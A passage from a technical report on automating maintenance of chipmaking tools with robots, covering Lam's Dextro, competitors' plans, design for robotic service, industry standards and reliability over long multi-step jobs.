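| Open the chamber | Technician | Not among the listed tasks |
| Remove worn parts | Technician | Probably, for some consumables |
| Clean the walls | Technician | Yes, side-wall polymer |
| Fit new parts | Technician | Yes, some consumables |
| Fit O-rings | Technician | Not among the listed tasks |
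| Tighten bolts | Technician | Yes, certain vacuum-sealing bolts |
| Pump down and test for leaks | The tool, started by a technician | No |
| Count particles and run test wafers | The tool and inspection machines | No |

The entry for removing worn parts is uncertain because Lam describes only installing parts, while Price refers to replacing them, which would include taking the old ones out. Price also says Dextro changes bags of photoresist and retrieves stuck wafers. Those claims are doubtful, since Lam's list includes neither task and an etcher has no photoresist supply.

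Dextro handles the steps where precision and consistency matter most, but people do several awkward ones, such as seating O-rings. An arm with a 5 kg payload also can't lift many chamber lids without a hinge or hoist.

### How far to trust Lam's figures

Nearly all the numbers on Dextro's performance come from Lam. Russell Dover, a general manager in Lam's customer support business, told Oitzman that one application takes up to 30 minutes, including docking and undocking, and that the same work typically takes two to four times as long by hand. That puts the manual time at up to one or two hours. The comparison leaves out the rest of the service, so the chamber doesn't necessarily return to production two to four times sooner.

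If one technician does the manual job and one operates the robot, the robot cuts the labour by half to three-quarters. The saving would be larger if one operator could run several robots at once, but it's unclear from Dover's description whether this is possible.

Lam puts the error rate for tightening the bolts by hand at up to 5%, which could refer to single bolts or whole jobs. If each bolt had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a joint with 20 bolts would contain at least one error 64% of the time. A fab could hardly function with that many errors, so the figure seems more likely to refer to whole jobs. Lam has not given a comparable error rate for the robot. A powered screwdriver that records its torque would also prevent many manual errors and would cost much less than a mobile robot.

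Lam claims that robotic installation of consumable parts is more than twice as accurate as manual installation. This is believable for a ring that has to sit level, since a robot can press with the same force at every point. But Lam gives no error in millimetres, so the claim can't be compared with the insertion experiments.

Lam also advertises sub-micron precision for Dextro. That can't describe the free movement of its UR5e arm, which has a listed repeatability of ±30 micrometres. It might describe a sensor, a special attachment or the final position of a part that a seat guides into place.

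*First of Its Kind* (Nimish, 2025) has the best description of wall cleaning, in a mock interview it reproduces that Lam wrote in the robot's voice. Lam ranks polymer removal as Dextro's most complex task, because the deposits form a different pattern in each chamber, and claims that the robot analyses the pattern and adapts as it works. This ability would be notable, because a fixed cleaning path might scrub clean metal in one place and leave polymer in another. But the interview is an advertisement and therefore poor evidence, and Lam gives no measurement of how much polymer remains after cleaning.

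Keeping people away from fumes is a more certain benefit. A robot can do this even if it is no faster or more thorough than a technician, as long as nobody has to lean into the chamber afterwards to finish the job.

The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from a customer, Samsung Electronics. Young Ju Kim, who led its memory etch technology team, credited Dextro's "error-free maintenance" with helping to improve yield and reduce production variation. Samsung has the data to judge this, but the statement was part of Lam's launch publicity and included no numbers.

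### Why chamber service suits a robot

One Dextro can serve up to 100 Flex chambers a month, according to Dover. At one half-hour task each, 100 visits would take 50 hours, about 7% of the month. The robot could therefore do several tasks on each visit, or spend most of its time waiting for chambers to cool and technicians to open them.

At 100 visits a month, Dextro could record 300 straight successes in three months, enough to establish a failure rate below 1%. The earlier estimate for a scanner joint was six years. The visits also give Lam a record of forces and torques from many nearly identical chambers, which would help it improve the robot.

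Not every fab has 100 suitable chambers close together. Lam's promotional interview gives a range of 50 to 100 chambers per robot, and at 50 the robot's cost per visit is twice as high as at 100. A fab with only a few chambers of each type would find it even harder to justify the attachments and training.

### What Lam has added since 2024

Dextro was still focused on Flex tools in June 2025. It covered six types of Lam tool by the end of that year, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, and eight in the first quarter of 2026, according to JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Lam also introduced a second generation of the robot, with ten times the computing power in a smaller footprint. The smaller size may matter more in practice, because a cart has to fit in the aisle between tools.

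On the same call, Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, announced that the first Dextro for a deposition tool would ship in the second quarter. Deposition chambers collect the same hard films that the tool puts on wafers, such as metals, oxides and nitrides, so a method that removes soft polymer from an etcher may not work on them. The robot's methods for handling bolts and replaceable parts should transfer more easily.

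After the second quarter, Lam could automate twice as many preventive maintenance tasks as at the start of 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of the following call, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Dextro and Lam's monitoring software had first succeeded with makers of NAND, the memory in solid-state drives, and were spreading to makers of DRAM, a computer's working memory. Archer did not name the new tasks, so it is unclear which gaps in the table they fill.

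Archer said adoption was rapid, but also that Lam was in the "very early stages" of introducing these services across its installed tools. Both can be true because Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in the field. If each Dextro covers 50 to 100 chambers, visiting every chamber monthly would take 1,000 to 2,000 robots. Lam has not disclosed how many it has delivered.

Lam's revenue is a poor substitute for that number. Its customer support business took in nearly $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 43% on a year earlier. But Lam's finance chief attributed the rise over the previous quarter mainly to upgrades of existing tools, with a smaller increase in services.

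### Samsung, Tokyo Electron and STMicroelectronics

In September 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung had formed its own dedicated organisation to develop robots and use them in its fabs. The first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, which Wang says still depends heavily on engineers. Samsung had praised Lam's Dextro robot almost two years earlier, so this continued reliance on engineers suggests that Dextro had taken over only a small part of the work.

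Samsung also has reasons to want a robot that isn't tied to one supplier. A fab contains tools from many suppliers, and a separate maintenance robot for each would be expensive and crowd the aisles. But a chipmaker developing its own robot would need detailed drawings and service procedures from all those suppliers, some of which sell maintenance themselves and may not want to share that information.

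Tokyo Electron, one of Lam's main competitors, is using Nvidia software to develop maintenance robots. AEI's *TEL Accelerates Fab Automation With NVIDIA AI* reported in July 2026 that the companies had expanded their collaboration. Tokyo Electron loads its tool designs into digital twins (detailed computer models) and trains robots on simulated maintenance before they work on a real machine. Simulated training could be especially useful because customers order the same tool in many configurations, and a robot has to handle all of them.

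A tool's maker is well placed to build such a simulation because it owns the drawings, but they show a clean, new chamber. A robot that opens a used chamber for service will find worn rings, parts stuck together by deposits and polymer of unknown thickness. Tokyo Electron would have to vary all of these conditions in its simulations, much as Ma and colleagues varied friction and stiffness to train their insertion policies.

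The robots are part of a wider programme called Epsira. According to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron, Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI, robotics* (2026), Epsira also includes AI analysis to lengthen the time between wet cleans and to diagnose faults. Lengthening the interval could save more labour than a robot does. If a chamber can run for 45 days between cleans instead of 30, the fab needs a third fewer cleans, and it also skips the cooling, pumping and testing that go with each one. Neither report identifies a robot that already works in a customer's fab.

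STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, has the largest announced plan for humanoids in fabs. It expects to deploy more than 100 over the next few years, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*, which draws on a Reuters report. A company video showed a humanoid loading a wafer carrier into a tool. Modern fabs do this with ceiling rails and other dedicated machines, but STMicroelectronics runs older buildings that would need extensive rebuilding to fit them.

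Loading a tool is much simpler than servicing it. A wafer carrier is a rigid box of standard size, and the robot puts it in the same kind of place each time, on the outside of a closed machine. To service an etch chamber, the robot would have to open the machine, use several hand tools, control its force on brittle parts, seat flexible seals and keep corrosive residue off its joints. The company's plan covers routine and physically demanding work, including "interacting with processing tools". That phrase could include simple maintenance, but the demonstration showed only loading.

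Even if humanoids never touch the chamber, they could still reduce the time technicians spend on a service. They could bring clean parts from the store, take away bagged ones and hold a lamp or a cover. These jobs need little precision, and a mistake outside the chamber would usually be easy to correct.

| Company | Robot's work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | Chamber cleaning, consumable parts, bolts | In production use, number undisclosed |
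| STMicroelectronics | Loading wafer carriers, routine labour | First robot demonstrated, over 100 planned |
| Tokyo Electron | Maintenance of various tool configurations | In development, with training in simulation |
| Samsung | Preventive maintenance as the likely first target | New in-house organisation |
| GlobalFoundries | General humanoid trials in fabs | Tests planned for early 2027 |

### Servicing an EUV light source

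The light source of an EUV scanner also gets dirty inside, but replacing its parts is a much rarer and more delicate job than cleaning an etch chamber. A droplet generator melts tin and fires it through a nozzle as droplets about 25 micrometres across. Laser pulses turn about 50,000 of these droplets into plasma every second. The collector, a curved mirror more than half a metre wide, gathers the EUV light from the plasma and sends it into the scanner.

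At that rate, the source uses about a quarter of a kilogram of tin a day. If one millionth of that tin settled evenly on the collector, it would add a layer about 0.1 nanometres thick each day. After ten days, the layer would absorb more than a tenth of the light.

Hydrogen flows continuously through the source to push tin away from the collector, and reactive hydrogen turns some of the tin that does land into a gas that the pumps can remove. Sensors and software make active alignment corrections at very high speed to keep the droplets on course and the laser on target. Newer sources can also take in fresh tin while running, so technicians no longer have to stop the scanner for every refill.

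People still replace the main parts. The droplet generator clogs or wears, and the collector loses reflectivity despite the hydrogen. To replace either, technicians shut down and lock out the laser, purge the flammable hydrogen and let the hot parts cool. Tin solidifies at 232 °C, so a part that moved easily while hot may stick once it cools. They then open the vessel, disconnect power and cooling lines, remove the old part, clear away loose tin and fit the new one with fresh seals. After a leak test and pump-down, they restart the droplets and align the source by measuring its light.

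Replacing a droplet generator usually takes hours. Replacing a collector takes longer, and on earlier machines it could stop a scanner for more than a day. ASML has since made the source vessel more modular, partly to shorten this work. As with an etch chamber, much of the time is spent on cooling, pumping and restarting, so a robot that replaced parts faster would remove only part of the delay.

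The collector is also too heavy for a robot like Dextro. An aluminium disc 650 mm across and 30 mm thick weighs about 27 kg, more than five times the UR5e's payload. Nothing must touch the collector's coating, so a rail or lifting frame that guides the collector in and out is safer than an arm of any size. A robot could help more with the work around the mirror, such as loosening bolts, unplugging connectors and collecting tin debris, but there is little public evidence that robots do any of this yet.

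A robot that speeds up collector replacement in EUV scanners could save a fab a lot of money, even though the job is infrequent. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners and replaces each collector every six months, or 40 a year. If a stopped scanner costs €2,000 a minute, a robot that saved two hours on each replacement would save €9.6 million a year. But at that rate, the fab would need seven and a half years to record 300 successes in a row, and a single dropped or scratched collector could cancel much of the saving. ASML could gather the evidence sooner by practising on a full-size copy of the vessel and combining records from all its customers.

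## Designing tools so that robots can service them

Designers can make up for a robot arm's weakness by changing the machine, as with a rail that guides a collector mirror out of its vessel. Many other service jobs are hard for robots partly because the tool's designers expected people to do them by hand. A hose clamp, for example, costs a few cents and fits almost anywhere, and the designer can leave the technician to work out how to reach the screw, hold the hose and catch the drips.

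The 2009 servicing mission to the Hubble Space Telescope allows an unusually clear comparison, because the same crew, in the same clumsy gloves, replaced some parts that engineers had designed for exchange in orbit and others that they hadn't. A new spectrograph the size of a telephone booth slid in along guide rails, and the astronauts still had time on that spacewalk to repair a camera. Replacing one failed circuit board in an older spectrograph took an eight-hour spacewalk. Michael Massimino had to remove more than 100 small screws, and NASA had built a plate that fitted over them to keep them from floating off into the telescope. A bolt on a handrail also stripped, and Massimino had to break the handrail off by hand.

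A gloved astronaut is a fair stand-in for a robot with a poor sense of touch, and astronauts had trouble even with parts designed to be exchanged. The bolt that held an old camera in place had seized after 16 years, and the crew had to turn it harder than planned, which could have snapped it and left the camera stuck. Using fewer fasteners leaves less to go wrong, but it makes each one more important.

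### Features that help a robot

A captive bolt stays attached to its part when unscrewed, usually because a collar or clip holds it. The robot can't drop the bolt into the machine and doesn't have to pick it up and line it up again. A spring under the head can also push the bolt up once it leaves the thread, so a camera can check that it is loose.

Tapered guide pins also make docking (blind-mate) connectors possible. One half of the connector is on the back of the part and the other is on the machine, and they join as the part slides into place. One half can usually shift by a fraction of a millimetre to correct any remaining misalignment. The robot therefore doesn't have to find a dangling plug, which was one of the hardest steps in the cable experiments.

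A replaceable module groups several small parts into one unit. The robot only has to swap the unit, rather than do a difficult repair inside the tool, and a technician repairs the old one later on a bench. However, the owner has to buy spare modules and scrap or repair a whole module when one small part fails.

The module also needs a clear approach path, ideally a straight line with room for the gripper on both sides and no cables across it. Printed markers let a camera system measure the module's position and orientation. They work best close to the joint. If the measured angle of a marker is off by half a degree, a bolt 50 mm away appears 0.4 mm out of place, but one 500 mm away appears 4.4 mm out.

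### Redesigning one part swap

For example, a technician replacing a 4 kg water-cooled motor drive by hand, in a cabinet behind a metal panel, might remove six panel screws, unplug two cables, take off two hoses and undo four mounting bolts while supporting the drive. That makes 14 fasteners and connections to undo and later refasten, including four on flexible cables and hoses.

In a version for robots, the cables and hoses stay permanently attached to a plate at the back of the cabinet, and the drive docks with the plate:

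| Manual design | Redesign | What the robot no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Panel with six loose screws | Hinged door with a large handle | Handle small screws and store a panel |
| Two plugs on loose cables | One docking connector | Find and turn a dangling plug |
| Two hoses with clamps | Two couplings that seal themselves when separated | Push a soft hose onto a fitting |
| Four bolts, drive held by hand | Rails, two guide pins and one captive screw | Carry the weight while fastening |
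| Technician checks by eye and feel | Switch that closes only when the drive is fully home | Judge depth from a camera image |

The robot now opens the door, loosens the screw, pulls out the old drive, pushes in the new one, tightens the screw and shuts the door. The rails tolerate an error of several millimetres, and the pins remove most of what is left.

The captive screw also solves a problem of force. If the connector has 60 contacts and each takes 1 newton to push in, the robot has to supply 60 newtons. Water at 5 bar pushes back on a coupling 12 mm across with about 57 newtons, so two couplings bring the total to about 174 newtons. A small cobot can't push that hard with much control. A screw with a thread pitch p, of which a fraction η of the effort overcomes the load and the rest goes into friction, needs a torque of

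T = Fp/(2πη)

For a force F of 174 newtons, a pitch of 1 mm and an η of 0.2, the torque is about 0.14 newton-metres, a light twist of a screwdriver. The robot therefore only has to bring the drive close enough for the screw to catch.

None of these changes requires a learned policy. They would also make the swap much faster for a person, so toolmakers can justify some of them without any robots. But a faster manual swap weakens the case for buying a robot to do that job.

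### Etchers that exchange their own edge rings

Some tools go further and remove the manual job. Replacing a worn edge ring normally means opening the etcher's chamber. But the ring is flat, rigid and only somewhat wider than a wafer, so the robot that already moves wafers in vacuum can carry it too. In an etcher designed for ring exchange, pins lift the worn ring off its seat, and the robot slides underneath, carries it out through the wafer door and brings in a new one. The chamber stays closed and under vacuum throughout.

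Exchanging the ring under vacuum can save much more time than using a robot to speed up each full service. Suppose the ring wears out every month, the other parts last three months, and a full service takes 12 hours. Ring exchange would cut the number of full services from 12 a year to four and save 96 hours, less perhaps an hour for each of the eight exchanges. A robot that shortened each of the 12 services by two to three hours would save only 24 to 36 hours a year.

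Lam sells etchers with ring exchange. In 2019, it announced that a chamber with ring exchange and automatic cleaning had run for a year between manual cleans. This was Lam's own result in a chosen process, and processes that leave heavier deposits would probably need more frequent cleaning. The doors, airlocks and robot must also be large enough for the ring, and a deep wall liner won't fit through a slot made for wafers.

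### Fusion machines

Fusion engineers had to design for robots because their machines become radioactive. The Joint European Torus (JET), a doughnut-shaped fusion device in Oxfordshire, ran with radioactive tritium fuel in 1997, which left its inside too radioactive for normal human access. In 1998, operators working by remote control took about four months to replace its divertor, the armoured structure that takes the exhaust heat. They used Mascot, a two-armed manipulator on the end of a long jointed boom, and felt the contact forces through a matching pair of arms in the control room.

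Much of the preparation went into adapting the parts. Engineers mounted many small tiles on larger carriers, so Mascot had fewer things to move, and fitted the carriers with guides and captive bolts. Operators rehearsed each job on a full-size copy of part of the vessel. Even so, remote work is slow. As a rough guide from nuclear plants, a job takes several times as long with a force-feedback manipulator as with bare hands, and can take tens of times as long with a manipulator that lacks force feedback.

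ITER, the much larger device under construction in southern France, has a divertor made of 54 cassettes weighing around ten tonnes each. The cassettes run on rails. ITER has not yet operated, but the target is to replace them all in about six months, or a little over three days per cassette. Robots must also cut the cooling pipes and weld them back together, because designers trusted welds more than detachable couplings next to a large vacuum.

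European contracts for ITER's transport casks, its divertor robots and the robots that service its particle heaters came to roughly €200 million. Much of that pays for coping with radiation and heavy parts. ITER's designers also have to provide a way to rescue any robot that breaks down inside, whereas a fab can send in a technician. Chipmaking tools should therefore be far cheaper to prepare for robots, and JET is the better example of what is possible when parts are light and have good guides.

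### Satellites and telescope mirrors

The American military's Orbital Express mission in 2007 used two satellites designed to work together. One refuelled the other and used its robot arm to replace a battery and a computer. The mission cost around $300 million. During one separation, a computer fault kept the satellites apart for about a week.

NASA attempted the opposite with OSAM-1, a mission to refuel Landsat 7, which was launched in 1999 with no provision for servicing. The robot would have had to cut through insulation and wire and unscrew caps that technicians had closed on the ground. By 2023, auditors expected the cost to exceed $2 billion, and NASA cancelled the project in 2024 before launch. It cited technical problems, cost and declining interest in refuelling satellites that weren't prepared for it. The two missions differed in many other ways, including an extra assembly experiment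 on OSAM-1, so their cost ratio is a poor measure of what good interfaces are worth. It does suggest that building a robot to refuel an unprepared satellite can cost far more than fitting a suitable fuel cap before launch.

Large telescopes come closer to what a scanner needs, because their optics are extremely precise and parts of them are exchanged regularly. The main mirror of the European Southern Observatory's Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have 798 segments. Each needs a new reflective coating about every 18 months, so staff will have to exchange one or two segments a day. A handling machine will lift a segment out and put a freshly coated spare in its place. Sensors at the segment edges will then measure the spare's position, and actuators will move it to within nanometres of where it should be. The handling machine can therefore be thousands of times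 less precise than the mirror. However, this system requires 133 spare segments, one for every six in the mirror.

### How long chipmakers expect automation to take

SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment and materials, published a white paper on automating preventive maintenance in early 2026. Korean members of SEMI's Autonomous Fab Working Group wrote the paper using a survey, interviews and a review of technical trends, according to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative* page. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports that the survey ran from 6 July to 31 August 2025 and had 79 respondents from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix.

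The best-known result is an average of 8.23 years, but accounts differ on what it measures. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, describes it as a gap of more than eight years between recognising the need for standards and deployment. Asia Business Daily describes it as the time respondents expected PM automation to take, and adds that about half answered ten years. The SEMICON Korea keynote *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, which shares the white paper's title, also calls it the time the industry anticipates for "full PM automation".

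The figure is therefore a forecast. The keynote describes current use as isolated pilot projects, so the delay is not over and cannot yet be measured. Counted from the survey, the forecast date is late 2033.

The forecast is also rough. If half the respondents chose ten years, which sounds like a round guess, the others must have averaged about six and a half. The respondents answered more than a year before robots such as Facet-0 appeared, so some might now be more optimistic. Samsung's timeline is shorter, though it covers the start of deployment rather than full automation. Samsung aims to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028, according to ETNews's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026).

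According to the keynote, 69 of the survey's 79 respondents (87.3%) named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle. Shim reports that more than 97% of component logistics, which covers how parts reach the tool, including their bags, boxes and labels, are not designed for robots. For example, a robot that can fit an edge ring still needs someone to cut open two plastic bags and hand it the ring. It isn't clear what the 97% is a percentage of, but it would match 77 of the 79 respondents, so it may be a share of opinions rather than of parts.

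### Are standards the obstacle?

SEMI concludes that technology is no longer the problem and that the industry lacks common standards. SEMI writes standards, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it set up the work with standards in mind. *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group* (Shim) describes the group's purpose as developing industry-wide standards. SEMI also told companies in the survey invitation that the results would guide its next steps on standards (Shim, in *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*), so people with no interest in standards had little reason to reply.

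If every tool had the same docking points, data formats and parts boxes, a robot like Dextro could work on etchers from several makers, which would be a large gain. But this standardization would not enable it to seat an O-ring. Facet-0 would still struggle with a socket lever, and the best cable-routing robot would still struggle with a thick HDMI cable. Samsung's year of technical evaluation also suggests that the technology does not yet work.

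Human technicians service tools from dozens of suppliers without a universal interface. Robots need more standardisation because they are less adaptable than people, so this need is partly a technical limit of the robots.

The first "structural" problem on SEMI's list is that tools don't suit robots. A toolmaker can fix that in its own products without waiting for others, and Lam used Dextro on its own etchers before SEMI had a standard for maintenance robots. The case for standards is stronger for fabs that buy from many suppliers, which would otherwise need separate carts, chargers, software and parts boxes for each brand.

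Wafer handling is SEMI's best precedent. Fabs that use 300 mm wafers carry them in a standard box, which sits on a kinematic coupling of standard dimensions at the front of each tool. A ceiling vehicle from one company can therefore put a box from another on a tool from a third. Hirabara (2026), in *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*, notes that full automation of material handling has advanced since 300 mm fabs arrived. But engineers had to standardise essentially one object, whereas the parts inside tools come in thousands of shapes. A common box and label for them are therefore more realistic than a common part.

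### Standards in preparation

SEMI's Japanese committee set up a Maintenance Robot Communication task force on 19 December 2025, by 14 votes to none. Tadashi Mochizuki of Tokyo Electron leads it, according to SEMI's *Information & Control Japan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025). The group's charter, SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form (TFOF)* (2025), covers messages between robots, tools, the fab's central software and parts cabinets. For example, before a robot opens a door, it needs confirmation that the tool has cut the power and vented the gas. Each pair of companies now has to agree on its own messages.

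The first document will be only a guide that describes how robotic maintenance should work and suggests detailed specifications for later. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026) schedules the committee's approval of the guide for 15 December 2026, and robot makers will have to wait until after that for rules they can build to.

A second Japanese group, also led by Tokyo Electron employees, is working on safety. Its own *Task Force Organization Form (TFOF)* (2025) covers robots that share space with staff, robot-tool interfaces, floor conditions and minimum aisle width. In South Korea, SEMI members are preparing a safety guideline for mobile robots, including those with arms. They rate the job "Extremely Difficult" and don't expect approval until October 2029, according to the project's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026). Companies can deploy robots before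 then under general industrial rules, but each will have to make its own safety case for hazards specific to fabs.

Samsung and SK Hynix each sent five to seven engineers to early meetings of the Korean Autonomous Fab Working Group, according to Cimetrix's *SEMI Standards Activities in Korea*, written by a software supplier's representative in the group. Competitors may still slow the work, since they have good reasons not to share details of their technology.

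Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026) reported in November that those two companies and the American memory maker Micron are nevertheless discussing a common way to charge mobile robots. The talks cover batteries, connectors, charging stations and the software that manages them. The companies have no approved specification or schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026). A shared charger would let a fab buy robots from several makers and save floor space, but it would not help the robots undo a bolt. That three large customers are starting with charging suggests that the industry is far from a common mechanical interface.

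### What redesign costs

Robots need space to service a tool. A module 300 mm deep needs 300 mm of clear space in front of it to slide out, plus room for the robot. Designers currently fill such gaps with pipes and cables. According to SEMI, speakers from chipmakers at the SEMICON Japan trade show in 2025 wanted tools that combined compactness, less labour and high availability. Robot access helps reduce labour, but the space it needs can make tools less compact.

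Detachable joints are also less stiff than permanent ones. If a part of mass m sits on a mount of stiffness k, it vibrates naturally at a frequency of

f = (1/2π)√(k/m)

A 20 kg part on a mount with a stiffness of 200 newtons per micrometre vibrates at about 500 cycles a second, and a 1 newton force moves it by 5 nanometres. On a quick-release mount with a tenth of the stiffness, the frequency drops to about 160 cycles a second and the movement rises to 50 nanometres, about 70 times the overlay allowance of the newest High-NA scanner. The scanner's control system can correct some of this movement, but engineers would be right to keep quick-release mounts away from the mirrors and stages. These mounts are much better suited to electronics, pumps and filters.

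Every self-sealing coupling adds seals that can leak. If each coupling had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a tool with 200 would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. Water damage to a scanner's electronics could easily cost more than the labour the couplings saved. ITER chose welded pipes because of the same concern. Toolmakers may prefer to keep hoses attached and move the joint where a leak would do less harm.

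Changing a part that affects the process requires requalification. A new edge-ring seat can alter the ring's temperature or the electric field around the wafer, which changes the shape of the holes etched in the wafer. A customer with 500 matched chambers may refuse an improvement that would make the next 50 slightly different. Changing the screws on an outside panel carries much less risk.

Tools already in fabs are the largest limitation. If Lam added 8,000 robot-ready chambers a year to the 100,000 it has in the field, and retired none, only 39% of its chambers would be robot-ready after eight years. Toolmakers could speed this up by fitting captive screws, markers and better couplings during routine servicing, but they can't add a clear approach path to a cabinet full of pipes.

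The savings also go to a different company from the one that pays for the redesign. Suppose a change costs €2 million to develop and €5,000 for each of 500 scanners, or €4.5 million in all. If it saved each scanner an hour of downtime a year, the owners would together gain €60 million a year, at the earlier figure of €2,000 a minute. The toolmaker would gain only what it could add to the price or save on its own service contracts. Large customers such as Samsung could give toolmakers a stronger reason to redesign by making robot access a condition of purchase.

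## Reliability over long jobs

Even if designers put captive bolts and docking connectors throughout a chipmaking tool, a robot would still need hundreds of steps to build or service it. With that many steps, even a high success rate on each one can leave a low chance of finishing the whole job without a failure.

### How failures add up

If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is

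p^n

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps would complete only 37% of 100-step jobs. To complete 95% of 500-step jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.99% of steps.

Facet-0, the computer-assembly system, averaged 82% over five tasks. If it had to do all five in a row on one computer, at its measured rate for each, it would finish

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 33%

of the computers.

The formula treats every failure as final, but a robot that misses a hole can often back off and try again. If it repairs a share r of its failures, the success rate for each step rises to

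p + (1 − p)r

Deng and colleagues measured r for disk installation before the robot had practised on the particular part. They compared their training method with a standard one, using the same recordings for both. The standard method copies past actions and gives more weight to those with better results. With it, the robot recovered from 44% of the failures it detected, and a person took over in 47% of trials. With their own method, the figures were 81% and 24%.

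If r is 0.81, a robot that succeeds on 99% of first attempts has an effective success rate of 99.81% per step. It would complete 100 steps in 83% of jobs, instead of 37% without recovery. Better recovery can therefore help as much as a large improvement in skill. But over 500 steps, the same robot would finish only 39% of jobs. The 81% covers only failures the robot detects. If it missed one failure in ten, r would fall to 0.73, and it would complete 100 steps in 76% of jobs.

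### When steps are not independent

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate how often a robot completes the whole task. In the graphics card test, Facet-0 aligned the card in 85% of trials, placed it in 95% and pressed it fully into place in 90%. Multiplying these rates gives 73%, but Facet-0 completed the whole task in 85% of trials. The most likely explanation is that the failures occurred in the same few trials, since a badly aligned card is also hard to place and press.

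When failures cluster in this way, more jobs finish without any, but the remaining jobs have more failures each. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job has one failure on average. If failures came in groups of five, about 82% of jobs would have none, but each of the rest would need several repairs.

Repetition can also lower a robot's success rate. Most experiments test one attempt at a time, and a person puts everything back in place before the next. In continuous work, each step starts with the parts where the last one left them, even if they are slightly out of position. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports that policies with high success rates in single trials deteriorated quickly when they had to repeat a task. To address this, the company recorded people repeating the task without a reset, so the policy also learned how one cycle leads into the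 next.

Some failures also share a cause. A robot with a bent fingertip will probably fail every retry, so r is lower for that fault than for a random slip. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run with 96 robots in which four stopped within two minutes of each other after a computer ran out of memory. A spare robot that depended on the same computer would not have helped.

### Trials that last hours or days

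Several companies ran robots for hours or days in 2026, though few reported how often people had to help:

| Robots and work | Length | Success | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running π0.5, logistics | 1 hour | 20% | 78 times an hour |
| Humanoid running Habilis-β, same job | 1 hour | 83% | 26 times an hour |
| Xiaomi humanoids sorting car parts | 8 hours | 98% in July, before the shift | No malfunctions reported |
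| Six AgiBot robots running a shop | 24 hours | Four of six finished | Not reported |
| Eight AgiBot robots testing tablets | 64 hours over six days | 99.99% | One case described |

Tommoro Robotics counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time or an operator stopped it. Deng and colleagues measured the share of trials in which a person took over. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time that a robot spends stopped or asking for help. These measures can't be compared directly, and a robot can lower any of them by asking for help too rarely.

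The tablet trial is the most relevant to toolmaking. At a factory in Nanchang, China, AgiBot's robots took tablets off a conveyor, put them into test machines and sorted them. According to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026), they completed 17,625 operations with a success rate of 99.99%, which means one or two failures. The 500-step job needs the same rate.

Reaching that reliability took a lot of debugging. Shanghai Observer's *打破两个全球纪录，智元第1.5万台机器人下线，6天直播成功率99.99%* (2026) reports that the robots started on a secondary line in December and joined the main line in March. Over the next 100 days or so, the factory found and fixed about 60 problems, including collisions between robots, positioning errors and lost commands. A scanner factory would find such problems much more slowly, because it repeats each operation far less often.

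The other trials are weaker evidence. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. Failures therefore fell about fivefold, but *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many parts the robots sorted during the shift. In the shop, one AgiBot robot could not manage the shelves, and another walked out after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. A livestream by the American company Figure passed 30 hours, but an investor described the conveyor as a loop that brought the same packages round again, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*.

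The 96-robot run gives a better idea of how often the equipment itself breaks down. Over about seven hours, the robots had 30 faults, 19 of them in computers or networks and nine in hardware. The faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' working time. At the same rate, one robot that worked 16 hours a day for five months, roughly the time it took to install the first High-NA scanner, would have about 33 hardware faults and 76 others. Industrial arms generally break down much less often than research robots. Most of the faults took only minutes to fix, but for a scanner that delay would matter less than what the arm was holding when it stopped.

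This run also tested a way to make robots more reliable without more human demonstrations. When a robot failed, software took the three seconds before the failure and searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments. Training then gave the matching moments extra weight. Across five tasks, the average failure rate fell from 19% to 2.7%. Stool assembly, the task closest to toolmaking, kept the highest failure rate, at 6.7%.

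The method needs a large fleet. With only eight robots, it made the policy worse at assembling stools and packing phones, possibly because the robots had too few successes to learn from. People also had to reset the scene and label each of the 9,834 attempts as a success or failure. A toolmaker with a few robots, each doing a different job, would probably gain little from it.

### Silent failures and what they cost

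A robot can recover from some errors, such as dropping a screw onto an open bench where it can see the screw and pick it up. In a silent failure, the robot records an error as a success, for example when a bolt feels tight because its thread has jammed. A robot can't undo damage such as a chipped ceramic ring, even if it notices at once.

*UniIntervene* (2026) reports that automatic camera-based failure predictors tend to become unreliable when parts fit tightly, such as when a memory module is not quite seated. Force readings can reveal such a jam, but not a missing washer or a connector in the wrong socket.

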